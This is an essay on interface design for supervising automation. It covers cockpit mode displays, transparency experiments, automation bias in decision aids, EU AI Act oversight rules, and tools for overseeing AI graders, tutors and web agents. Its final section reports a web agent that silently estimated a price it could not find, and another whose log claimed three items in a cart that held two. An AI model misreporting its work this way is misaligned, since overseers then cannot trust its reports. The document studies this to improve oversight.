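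A mode label is a few letters on the main flight display. To use it, a pilot has to notice that the letters have changed, recall what that mode does, find the current targets (possibly on another display) and work out where the aircraft will go. This is harder when the pilot is busy, which is also when modes change most often.

Suppose an aircraft is five nautical miles from the runway and 1,500 feet above it, flying at 140 knots over the ground and descending at 1,000 feet a minute. It will reach the ground in a minute and a half, after travelling 3.5 nautical miles, which is 1.5 short of the runway. At 700 feet a minute, it would just reach the runway. The mode label could be the same in both cases. If the display draws the predicted path from the side, the pilot can see whether the line meets the ground before the runway or at it, without calculating anything.

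Woods and Sarter think minor changes to the labels won't achieve much. They ask for displays that emphasise changes, show what should happen next and when, and let pilots spot something abnormal at a glance. They consider the moving map, which shows an aircraft's planned route from above, a great success and a model for such displays. They admit that an equivalent for climbs and descents is much harder to design, because the pilot has to follow altitude and time as well as position.

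A predicted path can also be wrong. If the automation is going to level off at 1,000 feet, a path drawn straight to the ground raises a false alarm. The prediction has to include the mode changes that are due, but some depend on events that nobody can foresee, such as a new instruction from air traffic control. Marking where each change should happen on the path would help the pilot see the assumptions behind the prediction.

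Redesigned interfaces that reduced or removed pilots' confusion and errors have existed for some time, and *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) reviews a handful of them. Yet the newest airliners still had much the same interfaces, and mode confusion was still contributing to accidents and incidents. Mumaw attributes this to money. Keeping the cockpit the same lets pilots fly several versions of an aircraft on one licence and spares the manufacturer the cost and risk of certifying something new. The "plan B" is an extra display that airlines could add to existing cockpits to show, in simple graphics, what the automation is doing and will do next.

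### How close the automation is to its limits

Automation can hide a growing problem by compensating for it. The heated tank from the previous section needs 168 kilowatts to deliver water at 40°C. Suppose its heater can supply up to 200 kilowatts, and the insulation slowly fails. The controller raises the power to 175 kilowatts, then 185, then 199, and the water stays at 40°C. An operator who watches the temperature sees nothing wrong until the heater reaches its maximum power. A bar showing the power as a share of that maximum would have revealed the trend much earlier.

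The same thing can happen in an aircraft when ice or engine trouble makes one wing produce less lift than the other. The autopilot corrects for the difference, and the crew may not know that anything is wrong until the autopilot can no longer correct enough. They then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human pilot making the same corrections would probably have told the rest of the crew that it was getting difficult.

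Woods and Sarter argue that alarms set at fixed thresholds, such as 95 percent of the limit, tend to sound too early or too late. A sound that plays whenever the automation makes a correction would be worse, because most corrections are routine. Woods and Sarter prefer feedback that grows stronger in stages as the automation has to work harder. They also warn against adding a separate indication for each problem as it comes up, because this would give the crew more data but less idea of what mattered.

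Seeing a problem is of limited use to operators who can't do much about it. In many systems they can only leave everything to the automation or take over completely, often when the situation is already getting worse. Woods and Sarter think operators should also be able to redirect the automation while it keeps working. In the tank, for example, an operator who saw the power nearing 200 kilowatts could reduce the flow of water and leave the controller to manage the temperature.

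### Experiments on transparency

Researchers now mostly discuss such displays under the name of transparency. A transparent display lets the operator see some of the automation's reasoning, plans or confidence. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of the same automation in safety-critical work. They found 17, about half of them military. The results depended partly on the operator's job:

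| Operator's job | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | measured once, with mixed results | no change | mostly more accurate; response times faster, slower or unchanged |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | better or unchanged | mostly lower; higher in one experiment | mostly faster responses and better detection, with exceptions |
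| Only monitor | 6 | better in one experiment, otherwise little effect | mixed | rarely measured |

Overall, van de Merwe and colleagues see a promising trend, with transparency improving performance and adding little or no workload. However, twelve of the experiments used students or other people without experience of the job, and some samples were as small as ten. An experiment with few participants could easily miss a moderate increase in workload, so finding no difference isn't strong evidence that transparency adds none. The results also depended on the measure. In one experiment, transparency improved situation awareness as measured by questions researchers asked after stopping the simulation, but not as measured by participants' ratings of their own awareness.

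More recent work with professional ship navigators gives some support. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but not workload.

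*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports one of the larger experiments, in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75 percent of the time. The less transparent version showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The more transparent version also showed the conditions the software had taken into account, such as the surroundings, and their expected effect on each vehicle. With this version, students used the advice more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and reported less workload.

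People can become more accurate by accepting more of the good advice or by rejecting more of the bad, and these aren't equally valuable to a supervisor. In two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, the improvement came mainly from accepting good advice, and people also became more inclined to agree with the software in general. In another experiment, by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues, people shown more of the software's reasoning rejected less of the bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice. If so, a detailed display may make some operators more confident in advice they should doubt.

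In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. Overall, this information made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students did pay attention to it, though, and rejected more of both the bad and the good advice when the software was only "somewhat" confident.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings, this time in a simple simulation of avoiding other ships. In another of their experiments, 72 students learned before starting which criteria the software used to recommend a turn, including the rule that a ship should pass behind the other one. They followed the software's advice more often and kept a safer distance than participants in a previous study. But the software in the previous study didn't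 take that rule into account, so the students may have trusted the advice more because it was more sensible, rather than because someone had explained it.

Pharmer and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis by Sargent and others of many transparency experiments. It found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and improved situation awareness. People also relied on the automation more, which helps only when the automation is right.

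### More to read

*Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* explains how transparency could either reduce or increase the mental effort required of busy people. A robot that reports why the road ahead is abnormal spares them from guessing, while long descriptions and complicated animations take effort to follow.

Two of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review found a higher workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display after researchers added symbols for the automation's motives, predictions and uncertainty. This measure is ambiguous, since people may look longer at a display because it is hard to understand or because it is worth looking at. In the other, the increase came mainly from the physical demand scale of the NASA-TLX. The task was done at a screen, and the experimenters thought that people had counted the additional reading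 as physical work.

The usual reply is that how information is represented matters more than how much of it there is. The best evidence for this comes from three experiments by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the pumps, valves and other components involved. Operators could also follow individual controllers and programs on dedicated displays, and they heard spoken messages about what the automation was doing. They responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which the messages identified both the equipment that had failed and the cause.

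In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant through a start-up. Two additional displays showed the automation's current step, its alerts, and its past and planned actions. This was very transparent by the usual standards, but it did not improve the operators' situation awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. The operators also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that monitoring the plant and the automation at once was too demanding, and that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant.

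That fits the case for integrated displays, but the third experiment also changed the automation. Software that runs an entire plant is harder to follow than software that runs one pump, and perhaps no display of it would have helped much. The first two experiments also had some separate displays, so they can't show that all the information has to be in one place. Even so, putting a controller's state beside the equipment it controls is a simple precaution. An operator who looks at a pump can then see whether the automation is about to stop it, without having to think to open another page.

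## How decision aids present their advice

A decision aid is software that gives an operator a diagnosis, prediction, warning or recommendation but leaves the operator to decide what to do. One example is a program that estimates how likely a patient is to need emergency care. Operators can in principle catch the software's mistakes, and how often they do depends partly on the form of the advice and when it appears.

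### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a decision aid's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead operators to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the aid gave no warning. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by researchers who test such software, describes an imaginary nurse whose dashboard marks a patient as low risk. The nurse moves on to other patients and discovers only after an emergency that this patient's heart rate had been rising for hours.

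Following an aid is often sensible. If the aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the operator alone would be right in 80, an operator who always agrees with it will make 5 mistakes instead of 20. An investigator who looks at one of those 5 will probably find that the operator ignored evidence. To show that the aid did harm, researchers have to compare people who had it with people who saw the same case without it.

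The term also doesn't specify why people go wrong. They may never look at the other evidence, or the advice may change how they interpret it. A reminder to check the data might help with the first problem but probably not the second.

### Four forms of advice

In the earlier example, a tank should gain 2 litres of water a second but gains only 1. Software that detects this discrepancy could present it in several ways.

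| Form | What the software might show | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Shut the inlet valve." | Decide whether to do it |
| Status or evidence | "1 litre a second is missing." | Work out the cause and choose a response |
| Critique | After the operator starts a second pump: "More inflow will not stop the loss." | Make a plan, then reconsider it |
| Recommendation with an explanation | "Shut the inlet valve, because the tank is probably leaking." | Decide whether the reason is correct and justifies the action |

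Real displays often mix these forms. A status message can be as wrong as a recommendation. For example, if the inflow meter reads too high, all four messages would mislead the operator, because the tank has lost nothing.

### Routes around thunderstorms

Much of the concern about early recommendations comes from an experiment on rerouting flights. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights with bad weather ahead. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map while the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each simulation began, using default limits of no turbulence and no rain. A serious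 weakness of the program was that it treated weather forecasts as certain.

In the second case the computer's advice was good. The storm looked smaller on its southern side, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten who saw an automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one.

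In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion was a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start chose it, compared with three of those who could ask for a route and one of those who only sketched routes. The program would have proposed a better route to the west if the pilot had allowed light turbulence and light rain.

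Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, report that four times as many pilots accepted a poor plan with one design as with the other. The ratio makes a difference of four pilots to one sound dramatic. If the designs had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The records of what the pilots did and said as they worked are more convincing than the count.

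Those records show that nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out routes on more than one side of the storm rather than simply accepting it, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask for a suggestion. Several of the nine drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's route without considering whether the storms beside it might move. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

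The early recommendation gave the pilots a default, which they examined less critically than the alternatives. It did not reduce the number of routes they considered.

The first case suggests why the sketchers were more suspicious of the forecast. The computer's route was reasonable but turned south close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the other groups took it, but only two sketchers did, and six sketchers flew farther north. Sketchers had to build the route one leg at a time, so they had to zoom in on the place where it could turn. The closer view made it obvious how near the storm was, and they began to wonder what would happen if it moved. Most of the other pilots judged a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine.

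Layton and colleagues therefore think that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. Pilots told to trust the computer less would still not have known to zoom in. The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make people think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee that this would matter in the first case. They admit that they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as the pilots did.

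People who did the planning themselves did not always produce good plans. One sketcher arrived at the poor eastern route without any suggestion, because he chose each leg by comparing only the next few points on the map. Another flew east around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. The researchers conclude that telling designers to keep people involved by automating less is too simple.

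One proposal is to have the computer find the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. This would keep the computer's advantage in searching for efficient routes. But people may fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* covers both groups and reports that seeing a recommendation early in their own evaluation can change how people assess the situation and weigh the alternatives. When the computer's limitations led to a poor recommendation, that recommendation could strongly influence the person to make a poor decision.

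### Status and command displays for icing

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require nearly opposite responses. Pilots lower the nose when the wing has stalled, but this can make things worse if the tail has stalled. The pilot may have only a short time to work out which has stalled.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a "smart icing system" that uses the entire aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring how ice affects its performance and control during flight. A display could then either report the icing and leave the response to the pilot, or show the pilot what to do.

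Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared these two options, which they called status and command displays. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, nine with a status display, nine with a command display, and nine with neither. When the information was accurate, both displays helped the pilots handle the ice better. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with neither. This drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

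The researchers recommend status displays for high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Status displays may work better because a pilot can compare a report of ice on the tail with how the aircraft is handling. A command to raise the nose is harder to check because the pilot must first work out which diagnosis it is based on.

The comparison is limited because each group had only nine pilots, and they received inaccurate information repeatedly within a short series of flights. In service, an aid might be right for years before its first serious mistake. Pilots would probably be less suspicious by then, so the experiment may underestimate the harm from a rare error. But longer experience might also teach them where the aid tends to fail.

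### Criticising the person's own plan

A critiquing system waits for the person to produce a partial or complete answer and then comments on it. According to a report by the Canadian defence laboratory DRDC Valcartier, such systems suit open-ended work in which designers can't give software all the relevant knowledge, or in which people don't want to hand over the decision. A critiquing system can be useful even if it can't solve the problem itself. For example, a program that stores a tank's capacity can flag a plan that would overfill the tank, even if it can't work out how to run the plant.

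The best-known test comes from blood typing. Before a transfusion, medical technologists look for antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix a sample of the blood with several kinds of test cell whose surface markers they know. If the sample does not react with a cell, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies against the markers that cell carries. The hard part is combining many such results without ruling out an antibody that is present.

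In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had a critiquing program with others who had no decision aid. Across four cases, technologists with the program had a significantly lower rate of wrong diagnoses (p < .000005). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value does not indicate how large it was.

That comparison pools cases of good and bad advice. A critic might do harm either by objecting to a correct answer or by failing to object to a wrong one.

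A technologist who has reached a correct answer should find it fairly easy to resist a critic's objection, because they have already worked through the evidence and can defend the conclusion. A critic's silence about a wrong answer is more worrying. If an antibody is too weak to react with a cell that carries its marker, a technologist who follows the usual rule will exclude it, and a critic that applies the same rule will not object. The technologist may take the silence as approval. A critic therefore protects people better against slips and forgotten steps than against a wrong assumption that is also built into the software.

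Criticism also takes time, since the person has to form a plan before the software can evaluate it. A critic that flags every harmless shortcut could become another nuisance alarm.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

Dane Morey and colleagues published a much larger experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to their own account in AI Frontiers, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant giving higher ratings to patients who had an emergency and lower ratings to those who did not.

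The participants saw the cases in four different ways:

- without any help from AI
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- with annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

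Performance can be more than 100 percent worse because it is measured by how well people separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without AI, nurses give emergencies an average concern of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a difference of 3 points. A 60 percent improvement makes the difference 4.8 points. At 100 percent worse, the nurses are equally concerned about both groups, and at 120 percent worse they are 0.6 points more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

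The researchers had reason to hope for a better result because the software and the nurses had different weaknesses. Nurses working alone easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong. But when they saw its misleading predictions for those same cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The participants did not reliably recognise when the software's predictions were wrong, and the predictions seemed to change how they thought about the patients. The follow-up analyses suggest that they were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the software. This is consistent with the flight-planning experiment, where pilots given a poor suggestion also put effort into the problem. If this explanation is right, telling nurses to take more care would achieve little.

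The annotations were a display of evidence, because they pointed to data without predicting an outcome. Shown alone, they helped less than the predictions when the AI was right and did less harm when it was wrong. Status displays had a similar advantage in the icing experiment, although the best and worst results were less extreme here, whether the advice was good or bad. Adding the annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results, so showing people the relevant data was not enough to protect them from a misleading prediction.

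Almost all the participants were students, and they judged records rather than patients. A nurse at the bedside can notice that someone has turned pale, so a misleading prediction might influence the nurse less. The published account also includes figures only for the extremes, so a typical prediction may be much less helpful or harmful.

### Why the average is not enough

A decision aid can improve people's average performance while making them much worse in the cases that matter most. For a simplified example based on the nursing results, suppose good advice improves performance by 60 percent and misleading advice worsens it by 108 percent, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the advice is misleading in one case in ten, the average change is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, an improvement of about 43 percent.

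A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the software. It wouldn't know that, in the tenth case, nurses had lost the ability to tell an emergency from a stable patient. On these figures, misleading advice would have to make up 36 percent of all cases before the average gain disappeared. (Much real advice is neither very good nor very misleading, so the true figure would differ.)

Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe the flight-planning results similarly. The aid improved pilots' average performance in finding fuel-efficient routes, but it occasionally made some of them do worse in situations it handled badly. Averaging is even more doubtful when it combines fuel and safety, because saving 3 percent of the fuel on many flights does not compensate for one flight between two merging thunderstorms.

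Morey and colleagues call their alternative Joint Activity Testing. Researchers select cases in which the software performs well, poorly and in between, then measure how well people perform with and without it on each kind of case. The results show how much good advice helps and whether people can recover from bad advice. The organisation then needs to estimate how often each kind of advice will occur and how serious the mistakes will be.

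This costs more than testing the software alone, and the researchers say it needs considerable planning and expertise. They developed the method and are building tools for it, so they have an interest in recommending it. But a cheaper test on routine cases can't replace it if the software rarely fails on those cases. The researchers also found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes. Layton and colleagues saw no relation between flying experience and performance either, although 30 pilots are too few to rule one out.

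Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial of CONCERN, a system that uses the worries reflected in nurses' notes to identify patients who are getting worse. Patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25 percent more likely to be moved to intensive care than those with usual care, and the trial also found fewer deaths. For a hospital that wants to know whether patients do better, this is more direct evidence than any laboratory rating of concern. A separate analysis of what happened to patients whom the software wrongly rated as safe would still be useful, because the hospital could then try to reduce those errors without giving up the benefit.

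*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) makes a different objection to the usual experiments. It argues that measuring trust, acceptance, reliance or accuracy on the task the AI was trained for can miss other ways it helps clinicians. For example, an aid might prompt a useful conversation between a doctor and a nurse without changing the diagnosis. Researchers should probably measure such benefits in realistic work too, but they still need to know how people perform when the advice is wrong.

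### What people and AI achieve together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. People generally did better with AI than without it, but often worse than the AI alone.

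Combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people. They also did worse when the task was to make a decision than when it was to create something, such as text or images.

A plausible explanation is that people who are good at the task can better judge when to overrule the software. But skill doesn't guarantee that they will recognise its mistakes. In the nursing experiment, nurses did well alone on cases that were difficult for the algorithm, yet still failed to overrule it on those cases.

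The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. Many AI systems have become far more accurate since, so the average penalty could be different now. More accurate AI would also outperform people more often, and in this analysis, people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse than the AI alone.

### Explanations and confidence ratings

Designers often hope to solve the problem by having the software display explanations or confidence ratings with its advice. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

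An explanation could still affect people without changing the average, if it makes them accept more good advice and more bad advice. A low confidence rating can make people accept less of both, as it did for the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment.

A confidence rating helps only if the operator is right more often than the software in the cases the software rates as low confidence. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, and 75 are right. It rates 60 as high confidence, and 55 of those are right. It rates the other 40 as low confidence, and 20 of those are right. An operator follows the high-confidence recommendations and decides the other 40 cases without the aid. If the operator is right in 60 percent of those 40 cases, they get 24 right, and the total rises to 79. If the cases are difficult and the operator is right in only 45 percent, they get 18 right, and the total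 falls to 73, which is worse than if they had followed every recommendation.

The confidence rating must also be low when the aid is wrong. A flight-planning aid that treats forecasts as certain could give a high confidence rating to a route between two storms, because its calculations leave out the possibility of the storms moving.

Explanations differ in how much they let the operator check. An explanation such as "The tank is probably leaking" mostly repeats the conclusion. "The meters imply a gain of 120 litres in the last minute, but the level shows only 60" gives the operator readings to compare, and may lead them to suspect a meter. This kind of explanation is close to a status display, and takes longer to use. The nursing experiment suggests that even such evidence may have little effect if people have already seen a persuasive prediction.

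### Delaying the advice

If an early recommendation changes how people interpret the evidence, designers can let them study the evidence first. A critiquing system does this automatically, because it comments on an answer the person has already reached. Other decision aids could hide their recommendation until the operator has recorded a provisional decision.

The flight-planning experiment is a weak test of delaying advice, since ten of the pilots saw a computer-generated route only when they asked for it. In the third case, three of them took the poor route, compared with four of the ten who saw it automatically, a difference of one pilot. Showing advice only on request also does not necessarily delay it by much, since one pilot who had to ask looked only briefly at the weather first.

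Requiring people to decide first would be a stronger test, but it has drawbacks. An operator may become attached to a provisional answer and resist good advice, and there may not be time to decide twice. An experiment could settle some of this by giving people the same cases, with accurate or misleading advice shown either before or after they give a provisional answer. Delaying the advice would have little value if it made people agree with the software less often without improving their choice of when to agree.

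### The case for a plain recommendation

The strongest argument for simply telling people what to do comes from tasks that software does better than they do. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a designer's commentary on the meta-analysis, highlights an experiment on detecting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people who made the final decision with the AI's help 69 percent. The advice made people much more accurate, but they would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

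Time pressure strengthens the argument, because a display of evidence does little to help a pilot who has no time to interpret it, and a critique helps even less if the pilot hasn't formed a plan.

The icing study's advice to avoid commands unless the aid is perfect may therefore be too strict. In a hypothetical case, pilots with a command display succeed 97 percent of the time when the aid is right and 20 percent when it is wrong, while pilots with a status display succeed 90 percent and 65 percent of the time. The command display would then produce more successes overall if the aid were right more than about 87 percent of the time.

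Now suppose there is less time, and success with the status display falls to 70 percent when the aid is right and 45 percent when it is wrong. If the command display's figures stay the same, it does better once the aid is right more than about 48 percent of the time. The best form of advice can therefore depend on how much time is available, even if the aid is just as accurate.

These thresholds assume that every failure is equally bad. If failures that follow wrong advice are five times as bad as other failures, the first threshold rises from 87 to about 97 percent. The thresholds also apply to the aid's accuracy in the situation at hand. An aid might be right 95 percent of the time in common icing conditions and only 60 percent of the time in an unusual one. Using the first set of figures, pilots in the unusual condition would succeed in about 66 percent of cases with commands and 80 percent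 with the status display. This is a realistic concern, because Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful in unfamiliar icing.

A decision aid can change the form of its advice as a situation becomes more urgent. Airliners' collision avoidance systems show pilots where nearby aircraft are and alert them to one that may become a threat. They tell the pilots to climb or descend only if a collision could be seconds away.

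## Interfaces for overseeing AI systems

Decision aids leave the final decision to a person, but many AI systems now do the whole job, such as grading exams or ordering food, and a person only checks the work. This is supervisory control in which the monitored process is software. European law will soon require such oversight for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights.

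### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets special design duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess students or work inside medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

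- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

For some systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, two people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

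An interface needs little more than a couple of buttons to let a person override or stop a system. Whether that person notices a malfunction depends on the display, and the article doesn't specify what a display should show. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when a person understands a system's limits well enough. Knowing about automation bias may also help little by itself, since the nurses who followed misleading predictions did not seem careless.

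These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as student assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and late preparations by the national bodies that will check compliance. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so some old interfaces could stay in use for years. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

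### In charge without a useful view

Suppose a program screens 400 job applications a day and passes about 120. The person overseeing it sees one application at a time, with a score and a button to override the program's decision. After an update, the program misreads dates in applications from abroad. It used to pass 12 of the 40 applications from abroad each day, and now it passes 4. Each rejection looks normal because the program rejects most applications, and the new daily total of about 112 passes is within the usual variation. A plot of the weekly pass rate for applications from abroad would show a fall from 30 to 10 percent.

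In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job properly. An overseer who can override any decision or stop the program may meet every condition except knowledge, and so see no reason to do either.

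Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, write that many organisations reduce oversight to one review step or a nominal approval screen, with little view of how the system behaves. They propose instead a design for software that rewrites medication instructions in plain language. Automatic checks flag problems, such as a dose that contradicts the medication data, and hold the text until a person has reviewed it. Supervisors also see trends, such as how often texts need review. A trend display might reveal the fault in the hiring program, if someone had thought to separate applications from abroad. Like other filters, the checks catch only the kinds of error someone anticipated, and Jerry, Moreno and Martínez have not yet tested the design with users.

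### Checking an AI's grading

In the 2025 study, Faas and colleagues worked with twelve people who had graded exams before, half of them computer science students and half psychology researchers. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the marks. They later called this inefficient, and it left people in every group feeling unsupported, useless or bored. One psychologist said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits. Participants thought it would be better to check a selection, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed.

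In a second session, the four groups built paper mock-ups of a better interface, and all of them added ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. A detail as small as an "accept" button beside every answer can lead people to think their job is to judge each one.

The researchers combined these ideas with a theory of work design to produce twelve considerations for designers. These cover variety and meaning in the work, understanding of the AI and of one's own role, feedback, freedom over when and how to work, contact with other people and with the AI, and a manageable load with clear responsibilities. They are meant to prompt reflection and have not been tested. The researchers analysed what people did, said and designed, so nobody knows whether a screen without an "accept" button would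 help people find more errors. They might find fewer if they skip the answers that contain the errors.

### Three months with a learning assistant

Overseeing a system for months may differ from doing so in a 20-minute exercise. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI chat assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. At that minimum, the tutors would read 480 conversations in twelve weeks, while the assistant had 2,493 interactions with students.

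The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In week 9 they made five changes to the interface and one to the assistant.

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | let tutors select chats, for example by length | tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
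| Save for later | kept a chat for another time | little discussed, but useful for taking cases to colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | showed comments on the tutors' own feedback | welcome, but too infrequent |
| Peer sharing | put a chat on a page for all tutors | created a sense of community |
| Student messaging | sent a note to the student | allowed targeted corrections, but students could not reply |
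| Revised assistant | changed its instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback | made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |

Seven of the eight tutors felt more competent at the task by the second workshop, and the eighth reported no change. But they still doubted that their comments made any difference. Although they liked sharing chats, seven rated the task as equally sociable or less sociable than before. The researchers suspect that the new feature made the tutors notice what had been missing.

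Tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what made a good answer from the assistant. The researchers argue that an interface can show people where they disagree, but people have to choose the standard themselves. In this case, the teaching team had to decide how much help the assistant should give. A plant operator rarely has this problem, because someone has already set the limits for the water level.

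Studies this small are good at finding common problems. If a quarter of all overseers had a difficulty, a group of eight would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one person with it, and a group of twelve would have a 97 percent chance. Such studies are much weaker at measuring how common a problem is or what a change achieves. The tutors had all six changes at once, for only about three weeks, near the end of a semester when their other work was increasing. There was no comparison group, and the questionnaires measured how tutors felt about the work rather than how many of the assistant's errors they found.

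### Reading an agent's log

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal someone has typed in by carrying out a long series of actions, such as browsing websites, running programs and editing files. Its operator can read a log of the actions, approve some of them in advance, or review a summary afterwards. One person may supervise several runs at the same time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had each participant run three tasks at once to see how they coped.

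The twelve participants worked at a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its display shows the plan, every action and short summaries next to screenshots. The person and the agent together got 16 of the 31 completed attempts wrong. The hardest task was calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

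Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in much the same way. The participant could see the cart's actual contents in the browser, but had little reason to compare them with the log.

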